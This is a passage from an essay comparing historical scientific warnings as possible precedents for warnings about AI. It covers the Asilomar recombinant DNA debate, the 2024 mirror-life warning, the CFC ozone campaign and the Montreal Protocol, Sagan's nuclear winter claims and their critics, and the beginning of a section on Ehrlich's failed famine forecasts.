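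The council also appointed an advisory board of residents. Cambridge Day reports that the members included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and that none of them had done biological research. They ran the inquiry like a jury, hearing 75 hours of testimony and deliberating for 25. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 Vellucci proposed an outright ban. The proposal failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and the council then adopted the board's rules without a dissenting vote.

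Congress considered going further than Cambridge, but none of the sixteen bills its members had introduced by 1978 reached a vote in either house. One threatened violators with prison and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg, who had first raised the alarm, now spent much of his time lobbying against such laws.

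### Was the hazard overstated?

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. That year Baltimore and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The advisory committee rejected the proposal in 1982, voting 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

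Berg and Singer concede that the people who had seen no risk at all were right. By 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. For most gene splicing, the warning was a false alarm. This is clearer than in the case of Y2K, because the NIH removed the precautions step by step and the predicted harm still did not appear. Controls remained on the cloning of toxin genes and the deadliest germs, so the absence of harm there is much weaker evidence that the warning was wrong.

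Watson decided early that signing had been a mistake. In 1977 he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters. Berg declined to answer when he was asked on television that year whether he had regrets. He later became proud of Asilomar. He and Singer argue that caution worked, because scientists avoided restrictive legislation and got rules that the NIH could relax as evidence came in.

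In 1974 nobody had good data on whether the warning was justified, and waiting seven months to find out was a small sacrifice. But the scientists were slow to use some reassuring evidence. At Asilomar, Anderson and another British researcher presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for people to think this through, and the fear that K-12 could become an epidemic germ lasted until a conference in 1977 dispelled it. Many of the molecular biologists knew very little about infection, which probably led them to overrate the danger.

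Critics also say the organisers of Asilomar chose the wrong questions. They restricted the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him with approval and argues that the later conflicts over genetically modified crops grew out of questions Asilomar excluded. Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left ethics out deliberately, because time was short and the applications were still speculative.

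The organisers also had a conflict of interest, since they were regulating their own field and some people in it stood to make money. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the Cambridge board, which had no such stake, reached nearly the same conclusion. That suggests the rules were reasonable and that the scientists had less to fear from a wider debate than they thought.

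### A warning about mirror life

In December 2024 another group of biologists asked their own field to hold back from creating mirror life. Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. The biologists worried that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and that it could spread without natural enemies.

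Thirty-eight scientists from nine countries published the warning about mirror life in *Science*. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* says that biologists had discussed the risk informally for decades but that nobody had assessed it thoroughly. The scientists also published a 299-page technical report, whereas Berg's group had published a single page. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that they asked funders not to support work towards mirror life and scientists to pause it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it, and they did not believe that anyone was currently trying to make mirror bacteria.

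The idea has quickly won official support. ECOticias reports that nearly 100 experts signed a statement in February 2025, at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, saying that nobody should create mirror life unless later research convincingly shows it to be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, but they considered research on individual mirror molecules low-risk.

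Most of this is still only recommended. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urge American policymakers to pursue legislation and treaties now because both take so long. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that a complete mirror organism would have no practical use, so the world would lose very little by not making one. Gene splicing, by contrast, promised insulin and a Nobel Prize, which made Berg's request much harder to grant.

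The warnings about gene splicing and mirror bacteria also differ in how they can be checked. Biologists learned that gene splicing was safe by doing it, first under strict containment and then under less. Making a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is dangerous would create the risk the warning describes, so if everybody heeds the warning, it may never be possible to show that it was right.

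### How spray cans could destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular because they hardly react with anything. They do not burn and are not very poisonous, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. Molina and Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what became of the gases afterwards. In June 1974 they published their answer in *Nature*:

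1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, and rain does not wash them out, so they accumulate.
2. Over the years, air currents carry them into the stratosphere, above much of the ozone.
3. There they meet strong ultraviolet light, which knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule.
4. The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
5. The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

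The fifth step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, and the atom then repeats the fourth step. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a critical account of the ozone scare, Rowland and Molina originally forecast an ozone loss of 7 to 13 per cent over a hundred years.

Each 1 per cent of ozone lost lets through about 2 per cent more ultraviolet light, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that each 1 per cent lost would cause an extra 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer. CFCs last for decades, so if governments waited until they could measure the damage, it would keep getting worse long after they acted.

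### Rowland asks for a ban

In September 1974, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, Rowland called for an end to CFCs in spray cans. He was now openly what Pielke calls an issue advocate. He later asked what use it was to have a science that could make predictions if people would only "stand around and wait for them to come true".

Manufacturers attacked Rowland at once. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, ran newspaper advertisements questioning the theory, and its chairman reportedly dismissed it as "a science fiction tale". The inventor of the modern aerosol valve complained to the head of Rowland's university. A trade magazine suggested that Soviet intelligence was behind the campaign against CFCs. The coolness of other chemists may have hurt Rowland more. According to later profiles, few chemistry departments invited him to lecture for almost a decade. His reputation recovered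 completely, and he, Molina and Paul Crutzen shared the Nobel Prize in 1995.

Rowland kept his credibility among atmospheric scientists partly because he published a finding that weakened his forecast. In 1976, he and Molina realised that some of the chlorine would combine with nitrogen compounds to form chlorine nitrate, which would keep it away from the ozone for a while. They published this even though the National Academy was about to report.

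By then the government had committed itself in principle. In June 1975 a federal task force had called CFCs a legitimate cause for concern and concluded that it would seem necessary to restrict the two main CFCs to sealed equipment unless new evidence removed the concern. This put the burden of proof on the manufacturers. The Academy's committee advised waiting up to two years for better data, but the agencies began drafting rules within weeks. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Many customers had already switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and aerosol makers could use propane and butane, which cost less than CFCs.

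### The shrinking estimates

The Academy revised its forecast of ozone loss three times in eight years. Each figure in the table is the eventual loss if the world kept releasing CFCs at roughly the same rate.

| Academy report | Predicted eventual loss | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | US agencies start drafting an aerosol ban |
| 1979 | 16.5% | The ban is in force, and other uses remain legal |
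| 1982 | 5–9% | A US plan to cap all CFC production has stalled |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Governments are negotiating a treaty without limits on CFCs |

The predicted ozone loss kept changing, although the theory did not, because the calculation depended on the speeds of more than a hundred chemical reactions, which chemists kept measuring more accurately. One new measurement in 1977 implied that far more chlorine would be free to attack ozone, and later ones implied less. The 1976 panel had been open about this uncertainty, putting the loss between 2 and 20 per cent. According to Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, when the Academy doubled its estimate, a British government report responded that such figures were of doubtful significance.

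Measurements did not support the warning either. In a 1981 assessment in the files of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), three groups of statisticians estimated that ozone had increased by between 0.8 and 1.7 per cent over the 1970s, with margins of error that all included zero. By 1984, as Reason points out, the Academy thought total ozone might even rise once other gases were included in the calculation.

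The lower estimates slowed policy, but they cannot have been the main obstacle. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed its cap on all CFC production in October 1980, when the Academy's forecast was at its highest. The cap would have affected refrigeration, foam and solvents, where CFCs had no cheap replacement, and companies that made or used CFCs formed an alliance to fight it. The incoming Reagan administration shelved the plan. The aerosol ban had gone through two years earlier, when the predicted loss was less than half as large, so the cost of complying evidently mattered more than the size of the danger.

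Nobody had much reason to repeal the aerosol ban, because the industry had already changed its products. The law also helped, because in 1977 Congress had told the agency to act against anything that might reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, used that clause to sue the agency in 1984, and the settlement set a deadline for deciding on further rules.

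The central estimate was also a poor summary of the risk because it assumed that emissions would stay level, and by the mid-1980s they were growing again. In 1984 three Harvard scientists calculated that ozone would fall much more steeply if chlorine ever exceeded the nitrogen compounds that restrained it, so the worst case had become more alarming even though the likely loss had shrunk.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

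In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. The drop was so large that they had at first suspected their instruments were faulty. Satellite data confirmed the drop and showed that it extended over an area about the size of the United States.

None of the models had predicted this, because they included only reactions between gases. Thin clouds of ice and acid form in the stratosphere during the polar winter. Rowland and Molina had expected chlorine nitrate to keep chlorine from destroying ozone, but on the surfaces of these clouds the compound turns into a form that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, it releases the chlorine all at once.

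The discovery of the ozone hole seems to explain only part of the treaty that followed. Governments had already signed a framework agreement on ozone in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared. In Montreal in September 1987, they agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was still in dispute. The aircraft measurements that identified chlorine as the cause came out two weeks after the signing. Still, the delegates all knew about the hole, and it must have made delay harder to defend.

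DuPont changed its position in two stages. In September 1986 it announced support for international limits on CFCs. It had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 because there was no market for them, and it now said they could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth producing. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict them alone, leaving their European competitors free to expand. DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out production completely.

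The treaty required regular reviews of the science. The first Scientific Assessment Panel reported in 1989, drawing on a study of CFC substitutes that fifteen producers had paid for. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved up the deadline for rich countries to 1996. By then the Academy's 1984 forecast of ozone loss looked far too low. NRDC cited measurements showing that average ozone over the United States had already dropped by 3.5 to 5.5 per cent since 1979. NASA scientists later simulated a world without CFC controls and found two-thirds of the ozone layer gone by 2065.

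### Rival explanations

Warnings led to the NIH guidelines and the aerosol ban without a visible event to confirm them, so such an event cannot be necessary for a warning to succeed. The ozone hole, the obvious candidate for explaining the ozone treaty, probably sped up the later phase-outs once chemists had traced it to CFCs.

The idea that warnings succeed when they make a narrow request fits the record better. Berg's group asked for a delay in two types of experiment, and Rowland began with spray cans. Science for the People wanted to stop nearly all gene splicing between species and failed. The atomic scientists, who asked governments to hand over their most powerful weapon to an international body, had also failed. But a narrow request may succeed mainly because it costs little to carry out. The cap proposed in 1980 was fairly simple and covered a single family of chemicals, but it failed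 because it was expensive.

Cheap substitutes clearly helped bring about rules on spray cans. Weakened bacteria helped gene splicers in a similar way, by letting them continue most of their experiments. In Montreal, however, governments agreed to halve CFCs before replacements for most uses were on sale. Producers needed only to believe that substitutes were possible and that regulation would create customers for them. The expected cost therefore matters more than whether substitutes are already available.

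Both sets of rules were easier to enforce because the NIH could withhold money from almost anyone in the United States who wanted to splice genes, and a small number of companies made the world's CFCs. But a handful of firms with a common interest can also organise resistance quickly, as the CFC makers did in 1974 and 1980.

Rules that could be revised reduced the harm from being wrong. The NIH loosened its guidelines when the danger from gene splicing proved small, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their rules when the danger from ozone loss proved large. At Asilomar, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had worried about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation", and the promise of regular review partly answered his concern. But the aerosol ban had no provision for review, so revisability cannot be essential either.

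In both cases the people facing regulation also feared something worse. The biologists at Asilomar had just heard about lawsuits and the Labor Department, and in 1977 they defended the NIH guidelines to try to head off an act of Congress. American CFC makers wanted a treaty that also bound their competitors, rather than a national law that bound only them. Unlike the other accounts, this explains why DuPont moved in 1986, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. It also suggests that the activists and politicians who exasperated Berg helped secure the moderate rules he wanted.

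## What did the nuclear winter warning cost its authors, and what did it change?

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues warned that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze much of the world, and Sagan told the public that humans might go extinct as a result. They relied on a computer model and had no such event to observe, which makes this the closest precedent for warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Within three years, better models had produced a milder forecast, and Sagan had lost standing with some other scientists. Officials in Washington accepted that the danger might be real but kept their nuclear strategy. The warning may have had more influence in Moscow, although the main evidence is Mikhail Gorbachev's later statements about it.

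### From burning cities to frozen fields

Scientists discovered the possibility of nuclear winter by accident. In 1982 the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked Paul Crutzen, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina, to write about the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere. According to a 1988 analysis of the controversy by the social scientist Brian Martin, Crutzen and the chemist John Birks set out to calculate the damage to the ozone layer. They found there would be little, because the superpowers had replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones that would send less nitrogen oxide high into the air. But they also happened to think about smoke from the fires, and quick calculations showed that it could block much of the sunlight.

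Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, worked out how cold it would get, which Crutzen and Birks had not done. He worked with Sagan and three NASA scientists, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack. Some of the five had studied a dust storm that covered Mars in 1971. The dust absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and left the ground much colder. Their paper, *Nuclear winter* (1983), appeared in *Science*, and people soon called it TTAPS, after the authors' initials.

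A nuclear explosion above a city starts fires over a wide area. Burning buildings and fuel give off black smoke, and the strongest fires can carry it many kilometres up. Soot blocks sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape to space, so the ground cools. The sun also heats the soot and the air around it, which helps keep the smoke aloft. Smoke that gets above the weather, where rain can't wash it out, may stay there for years.

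The TTAPS group estimated the amount of smoke by multiplying four numbers: the area that would catch fire, the weight of flammable material per unit of area, the share of that material that would burn, and the share of the burned material that would rise as smoke. Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article from 1985, sets out these steps. The baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons and 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the explosive power falling on cities and industry. The group calculated that it would produce 225 million tons of smoke. Nobody knew any of the four numbers well, and an error in one would change the total by the same proportion.

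The group then used a one-dimensional model, which calculates how light and heat move up and down through a single column of air and ignores sideways movement. As Physics Today explained, they assumed the smoke spread instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. The model therefore had no gaps in the smoke for sunlight to come through, and no winds to bring warm air from the sea. In many of the wars they simulated, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They called their results "necessarily imprecise" but considered the most probable effects serious.

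Their most surprising result was that a war of only 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenal, could be almost as bad as the baseline war. The scenario had 1,000 bombs exploding over the centres of 100 cities, about half as many explosions as hit cities in the baseline, though people often took it to mean a hundred bombs on a hundred cities. It also assumed that 3.3 per cent of the material burned in city centres rose as smoke, compared with 1.1 per cent in the baseline. Martin argues that any militarily realistic attack with 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

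### What the public heard

Nearly 100 scientists examined the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. That month the organisers of a public conference hired a public relations firm, whose chairman later put the cost of the campaign at $100,000, according to *Reason*. Sagan's popular article came out on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with more than ten million readers. The conference opened in Washington the next day, on Halloween, and Sagan told the audience he wished his account "were only a ghost story", as Fellman reports in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. *Science* did not publish the TTAPS paper, which contained the calculations, until 23 December, nearly eight weeks after *Parade* published the conclusions.

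Sagan's *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), gave a temperature of −25°C for land away from the coasts. That was fair, since the baseline calculation gave −23°C. Elsewhere Sagan made stronger claims than the papers he relied on. The TTAPS group had written that the threshold for severe effects "may be very low", but Sagan told *Parade* readers that it was very low.

He also strengthened the claim about extinction. The TTAPS group had warned of "a serious threat to human survivors". In a companion paper in the same issue of *Science*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and nineteen others, including Sagan, concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". In *Parade* he called it "a real possibility". None of the three texts gave a probability, so a reader could take the *Parade* phrase to mean anything from one chance in a thousand to one in two.

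The biologists had little to support even the weaker wording. Martin notes that they raised extinction only in their summary and conclusion, without explaining how everyone would die. They had also focused on a 10,000-megaton war with unusually severe assumptions. He suggests Tasmania as a counterexample. The island is far from any likely target and has hydroelectric power and enough sheep to feed its small population through a failed harvest.

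Sagan told *Parade* readers that nobody could test the theory and that the group might have left out something important. But he argued that earlier surprises about nuclear weapons, such as fallout and ozone loss, had usually made the outlook worse. He asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that the results would be better or worse than calculated. That question is reasonable for someone deciding how many weapons to keep, but a scientist estimating a temperature should not lean either way. Much of the later argument came from confusing these two tasks, because the proponents thought they had to show that the worst case was possible, while their critics wanted to know what was likely.

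The organisers of the Washington conference had ruled out discussion of policy. When the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be committing suicide, Sagan said that this was a policy question. Pressed again, he replied that if "Nation A" made an effective first strike on "Nation B", Nation A had probably killed itself. Pielke would call this stealth issue advocacy, though anyone in the hall could have recognised it as advocacy.

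Sagan soon gave up the pretence. His *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), published in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, argued openly for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals by more than 90 per cent. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic ones. He explained that extinction mattered so much to him because of the future lives it would prevent. If humanity could otherwise expect to last another ten million years, there would be some 500 trillion of them, a million times the number of deaths in a war that killed hundreds of millions.

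The threshold gave governments a number to aim for, but it was one of the weakest parts of the science, and later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. Sagan acknowledged that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, from 40 degrees to 30. He ignored this correction "to provide a small margin of safety", although he also ignored an effect that might have made the cold last longer. Sagan had begun his essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims, and three years later a critic printed that sentence above an attack on him.

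### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwait oil fires

Some early checks supported the warning. In August 1983 scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, finished an internal study which found that a war of about the same size could cool continental land by up to 30°C. They called their results in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS but stressed the uncertainties. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports that Edward Teller, Livermore's founder and Pauling's old opponent, was surprised by the TTAPS findings and looked for ways to weaken them. Even so, he wrote that the possibility of nuclear winter "has not been excluded", which is almost exactly what the biologists had said about extinction.

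Three-dimensional models, which include winds and oceans, came next. In 1984 *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* reported that the middle of a continent could drop well below freezing within days, in any season. But the researchers had fixed the smoke in place for one to three weeks. As modellers let the smoke move and rain remove some of it, the predicted cooling shrank. A later review, *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense*, put it at 15 to 25°C for a summer war and only a few degrees for a winter one. Sagan had estimated 40 degrees and allowed for a 30 per cent reduction. The review's figures removed about 40 to 60 per cent of his estimate for summer and nearly all of it for winter.

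Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who described the "double ethical bind", had done some of this work with his colleague Starley Thompson. In 1986 they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the apocalyptic conclusions of the first studies had become extremely improbable, and suggested "nuclear autumn" as a better name. They objected when people took this as a rejection of the whole idea, and they had good reason to. According to Sagan's essay, cooling of 12 to 15°C was enough to wipe out American wheat and corn, so a summer war would still have destroyed the harvest. An international review involving hundreds of scientists had concluded in 1985 that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it, mostly from hunger.

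The newer models therefore weakened the claim about extinction far more than the claim about famine. But "nuclear autumn" sounds harmless, and the public had heard mainly about freezing and extinction. The TTAPS authors lowered their own estimates in 1990, as Browne reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (1990).

The following January, with war over Kuwait about to begin, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, a longstanding critic, said on television that the smoke would stay low and rain out within days. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, which burned until November. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the ground beneath it by several degrees, but very little reached the stratosphere, and Asian farming was not disrupted.

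This was a clear failure, and Sagan later included it in a published list of his own mistakes, saying he had not stressed the uncertainty enough. The failure was weaker evidence against nuclear winter, because the wells gave off much less smoke than hundreds of burning cities would, and over nine months rather than a few days. The fires did show that sunlight does not always lift black smoke into the stratosphere, and that Sagan had been too confident in predicting how high smoke would rise.

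### How much of the criticism was fair?

The TTAPS group reasonably began with a one-dimensional model, since nobody yet had a good three-dimensional one for smoke, and they published their assumptions. Their main scientific mistake was probably the 100-megaton result, which depended on an unrealistic attack and a high estimate of the smoke it would produce. No later study has refuted the basic finding that enough soot at a high enough altitude would cool the earth.

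Sagan's presentation was harder to defend. About 100 scientists had examined the findings in April, but he took the most alarming parts of an uncertain calculation to the public weeks before most others could read the paper. He also told his readers that there seemed to be agreement on the overall conclusion. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes George Rathjens calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Rathjens supported arms control, and Sagan had thanked him for commenting on a draft of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who also had no obvious reason to protect the arms race, wrote in *Nature* that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

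Russell Seitz, a Harvard associate who favoured American military strength, went further and called the theory a political campaign. His *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (*Wall Street Journal*, 1986) compared it to the "Population Bomb", the title of Ehrlich's earlier book predicting famine. The TTAPS authors defended their peer review and results but also attacked Seitz himself. Turco called him a stock investment consultant dabbling in atmospheric physics. Martin found this at least partly wrong, since Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard at the time and had published peer-reviewed work. The TTAPS authors also avoided Seitz's strongest point, that the scientists had political aims, which Sagan had plainly set out in *Foreign Affairs*.

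Some critics would have attacked Sagan however carefully he wrote. Teller was promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space, which lost much of its appeal if even the few warheads that got through could ruin the climate. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes how a group of scientists founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to support the initiative, and the institute later used similar methods against climate science. Several of the critics, including Teller and Singer, had played down environmental or nuclear dangers before, while Ehrlich had a record of predicting disasters.

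After the nuclear winter warning, Sagan got most of the public credit and took most of the abuse. The columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". According to Smithsonian magazine, Sagan had not contributed much of the science, but the group needed his fame. The director of the NASA centre where three of the authors worked was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration and objected to the work until Sagan intervened.

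In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting Sagan. Many of them had long disliked his television work, so the nuclear winter warning can't be the whole reason, and two years later the academy gave him a medal for public service. He did not lose his passport, as Pauling had. The American Physical Society had already given Crutzen, Birks and the TTAPS authors an award for physics in the public interest. Toon still publishes on the subject. The warning seems to have done little harm to anyone except Sagan, and it may have helped the others.

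### Washington accepts the danger and keeps its strategy

American officials took nuclear winter more seriously than its harshest critics did. In February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon, gave a briefing that described the cooling as "atmospheric trauma". A 1988 study by several government agencies, also among the documents published by the National Security Archive (2022), projected severe disruption of food production and distribution. Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". In a 1985 interview he mentioned the year without a summer after a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption, and wondered what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that.

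Congress heard Sagan and Teller in 1984 and ordered the Pentagon to assess the research. In March 1985 the Pentagon reported that the effect might be real, but concluded that it only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which was already the aim of the existing policy of deterrence. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes the report's warning against relaxing in the hope that fear of the climate effects would restrain the Soviet Union. At a hearing that month, Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used the science to justify its policies without reconsidering them. He said he would have given the report a D, or perhaps a C minus if he was in a good mood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*.

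The Pentagon's answer was self-serving but not illogical. The warning established at most that a large nuclear war would be even worse than people had thought. Everyone already wanted to avoid one, but they disagreed about whether fewer weapons would make it less likely. Reason argued from the same science for more accurate weapons, missile defences and fallout shelters. Australia's government used nuclear winter to defend its alliance with the United States, reasoning that if everyone would suffer anyway, removing American bases would not make Australians any safer. The scientists who warned about ozone loss did not have this difficulty, because anyone who accepted that CFCs destroyed ozone could see that the remedy was to release fewer CFCs.

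The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) concluded that the possibility of nuclear winter has had "very little—if any—impact" on American nuclear strategy. Scouras and colleagues think interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended, but also because the remedies were impractical, science was mixed with politics, and nobody could resolve the uncertainties.

### What Gorbachev said about it

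Soviet scientists joined the research early, and one of the first three-dimensional simulations came from Moscow. The theory embarrassed Reagan, which made it useful to the Soviet government, and the Pentagon complained that the Soviets were repeating American findings as propaganda. In December 1984 the CIA admitted that Soviet leaders' private views on nuclear winter were "not known", according to an assessment available in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*.

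Gorbachev took power three months later. He mentioned Sagan's influence when he met Reagan in 1988. In a 1994 interview quoted by Zubok in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, after he had lost office, he said that he already knew the report on nuclear winter when he received control of the Soviet weapons. In 2000 he told a journalist that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

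It is still hard to know how much the nuclear winter warning influenced Gorbachev. In the 1994 interview he also recalled that a thousandth of the accumulated weapons was enough to destroy all life on earth. By Sagan's figures that was about 15 megatons, far less than even the TTAPS group had thought dangerous to the climate. Gorbachev had evidently understood the general message but forgotten, or never learned, the details. He also had a failing economy that could not support the arms race, and in 1986 the Chernobyl reactor accident showed him what a much smaller nuclear disaster could do.

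The 1987 treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan signed abolished a class of missiles, and larger cuts followed. Scientists who still work on nuclear winter give the theory some of the credit. Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* claims that the two leaders recognised the environmental danger and devised treaties to reduce it. But negotiators did not aim for Sagan's threshold, and the world still has roughly 12,000 warheads, at least six times his upper figure.

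Historians disagree about the warning's effect partly because they look for different things. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the episode, looked mainly at American policy and found that the warning had changed very little. Paul Rubinson looks at the public argument and finds that the warning made nuclear weapons harder to defend on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Both findings can be true. The journalist Andrew Revkin has suggested that by the time the forecast had softened from nuclear winter to nuclear autumn, it "kind of already did the job" (quoted in The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War*, 2016). If he is right, that is a troubling defence of overstatement, but nothing Gorbachev said shows that a more careful warning about worldwide famine would have moved him less.

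### The science since 2007

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when scientists, including some who had worked on it in the 1980s, calculated that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole earth enough to damage harvests. They also found that a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the earth as much as the last ice age did, even with their smaller modern arsenals. But researchers at Los Alamos, one of the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found negligible effects on the climate.

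Congress asked the National Academies for an independent assessment in 2021, and a committee published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes how the committee divided the problem into six steps:

1. how countries would use the weapons
2. what fires would follow
3. how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere
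4. how the climate would respond
5. what would happen to plants and animals
6. what would happen to human societies

The committee found broad agreement that large amounts of smoke in the stratosphere would cool the earth substantially, but the studies conflicted on how much smoke would get there. The committee mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible and concluded that the uncertainties were too great to predict how severe the cooling would be or how it would affect people.

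That is close to what the academy's research council had concluded forty years earlier, when it called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" with large uncertainties. The main gap in knowledge has hardly narrowed either, because researchers can't burn a modern city to track the smoke. They have to rely on evidence from forest fires, wartime bombing and computer simulations of burning streets.

Ross attributes much of the disagreement to who the scientists work for. University scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear arms, mostly doubt it. He complains that the laboratories do not work with university researchers, who learn of the laboratories' studies from conferences and publications. The pattern is real, but it had important exceptions in the 1980s. Livermore's own study broadly agreed with TTAPS, and Schneider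 and Emanuel, who worked on weather and climate at civilian institutions, were among those who thought the early claims went too far.

A United Nations scientific panel is now studying the physical and social effects of nuclear war, on scales from local to global. Its report is due in 2027 and will be the UN's first on the subject since 1988.

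## Do scientists overstate catastrophe or understate it?

Scientists have done both, and which they do seems to depend partly on where they are speaking. Individuals addressing the public have often given dates for disasters that never happened, while committees writing official reports have sometimes been slow to recognise how fast things were getting worse. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s failed completely. The climatologist James Hansen's 1988 forecast of global warming was too high, but it got the direction right and the size roughly right.

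### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich, who later led the biologists' paper on nuclear winter, was a Stanford entomologist almost unknown to the public when he published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* describes it as a quickly written, cheaply bound paperback. Ehrlich wrote on the first page that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". According to The Conversation, the book sold more than 2 million copies and Ehrlich appeared on the *Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

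In 1970 Ehrlich went further and forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve within the coming decade, according to Angry Bear's *Paul Ehrlich and me* (2026). About 45 million people a year were then dying of all causes, so he expected hunger alone to kill at least twice as many. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed a few million people during the 1970s, but the world's death rate fell.

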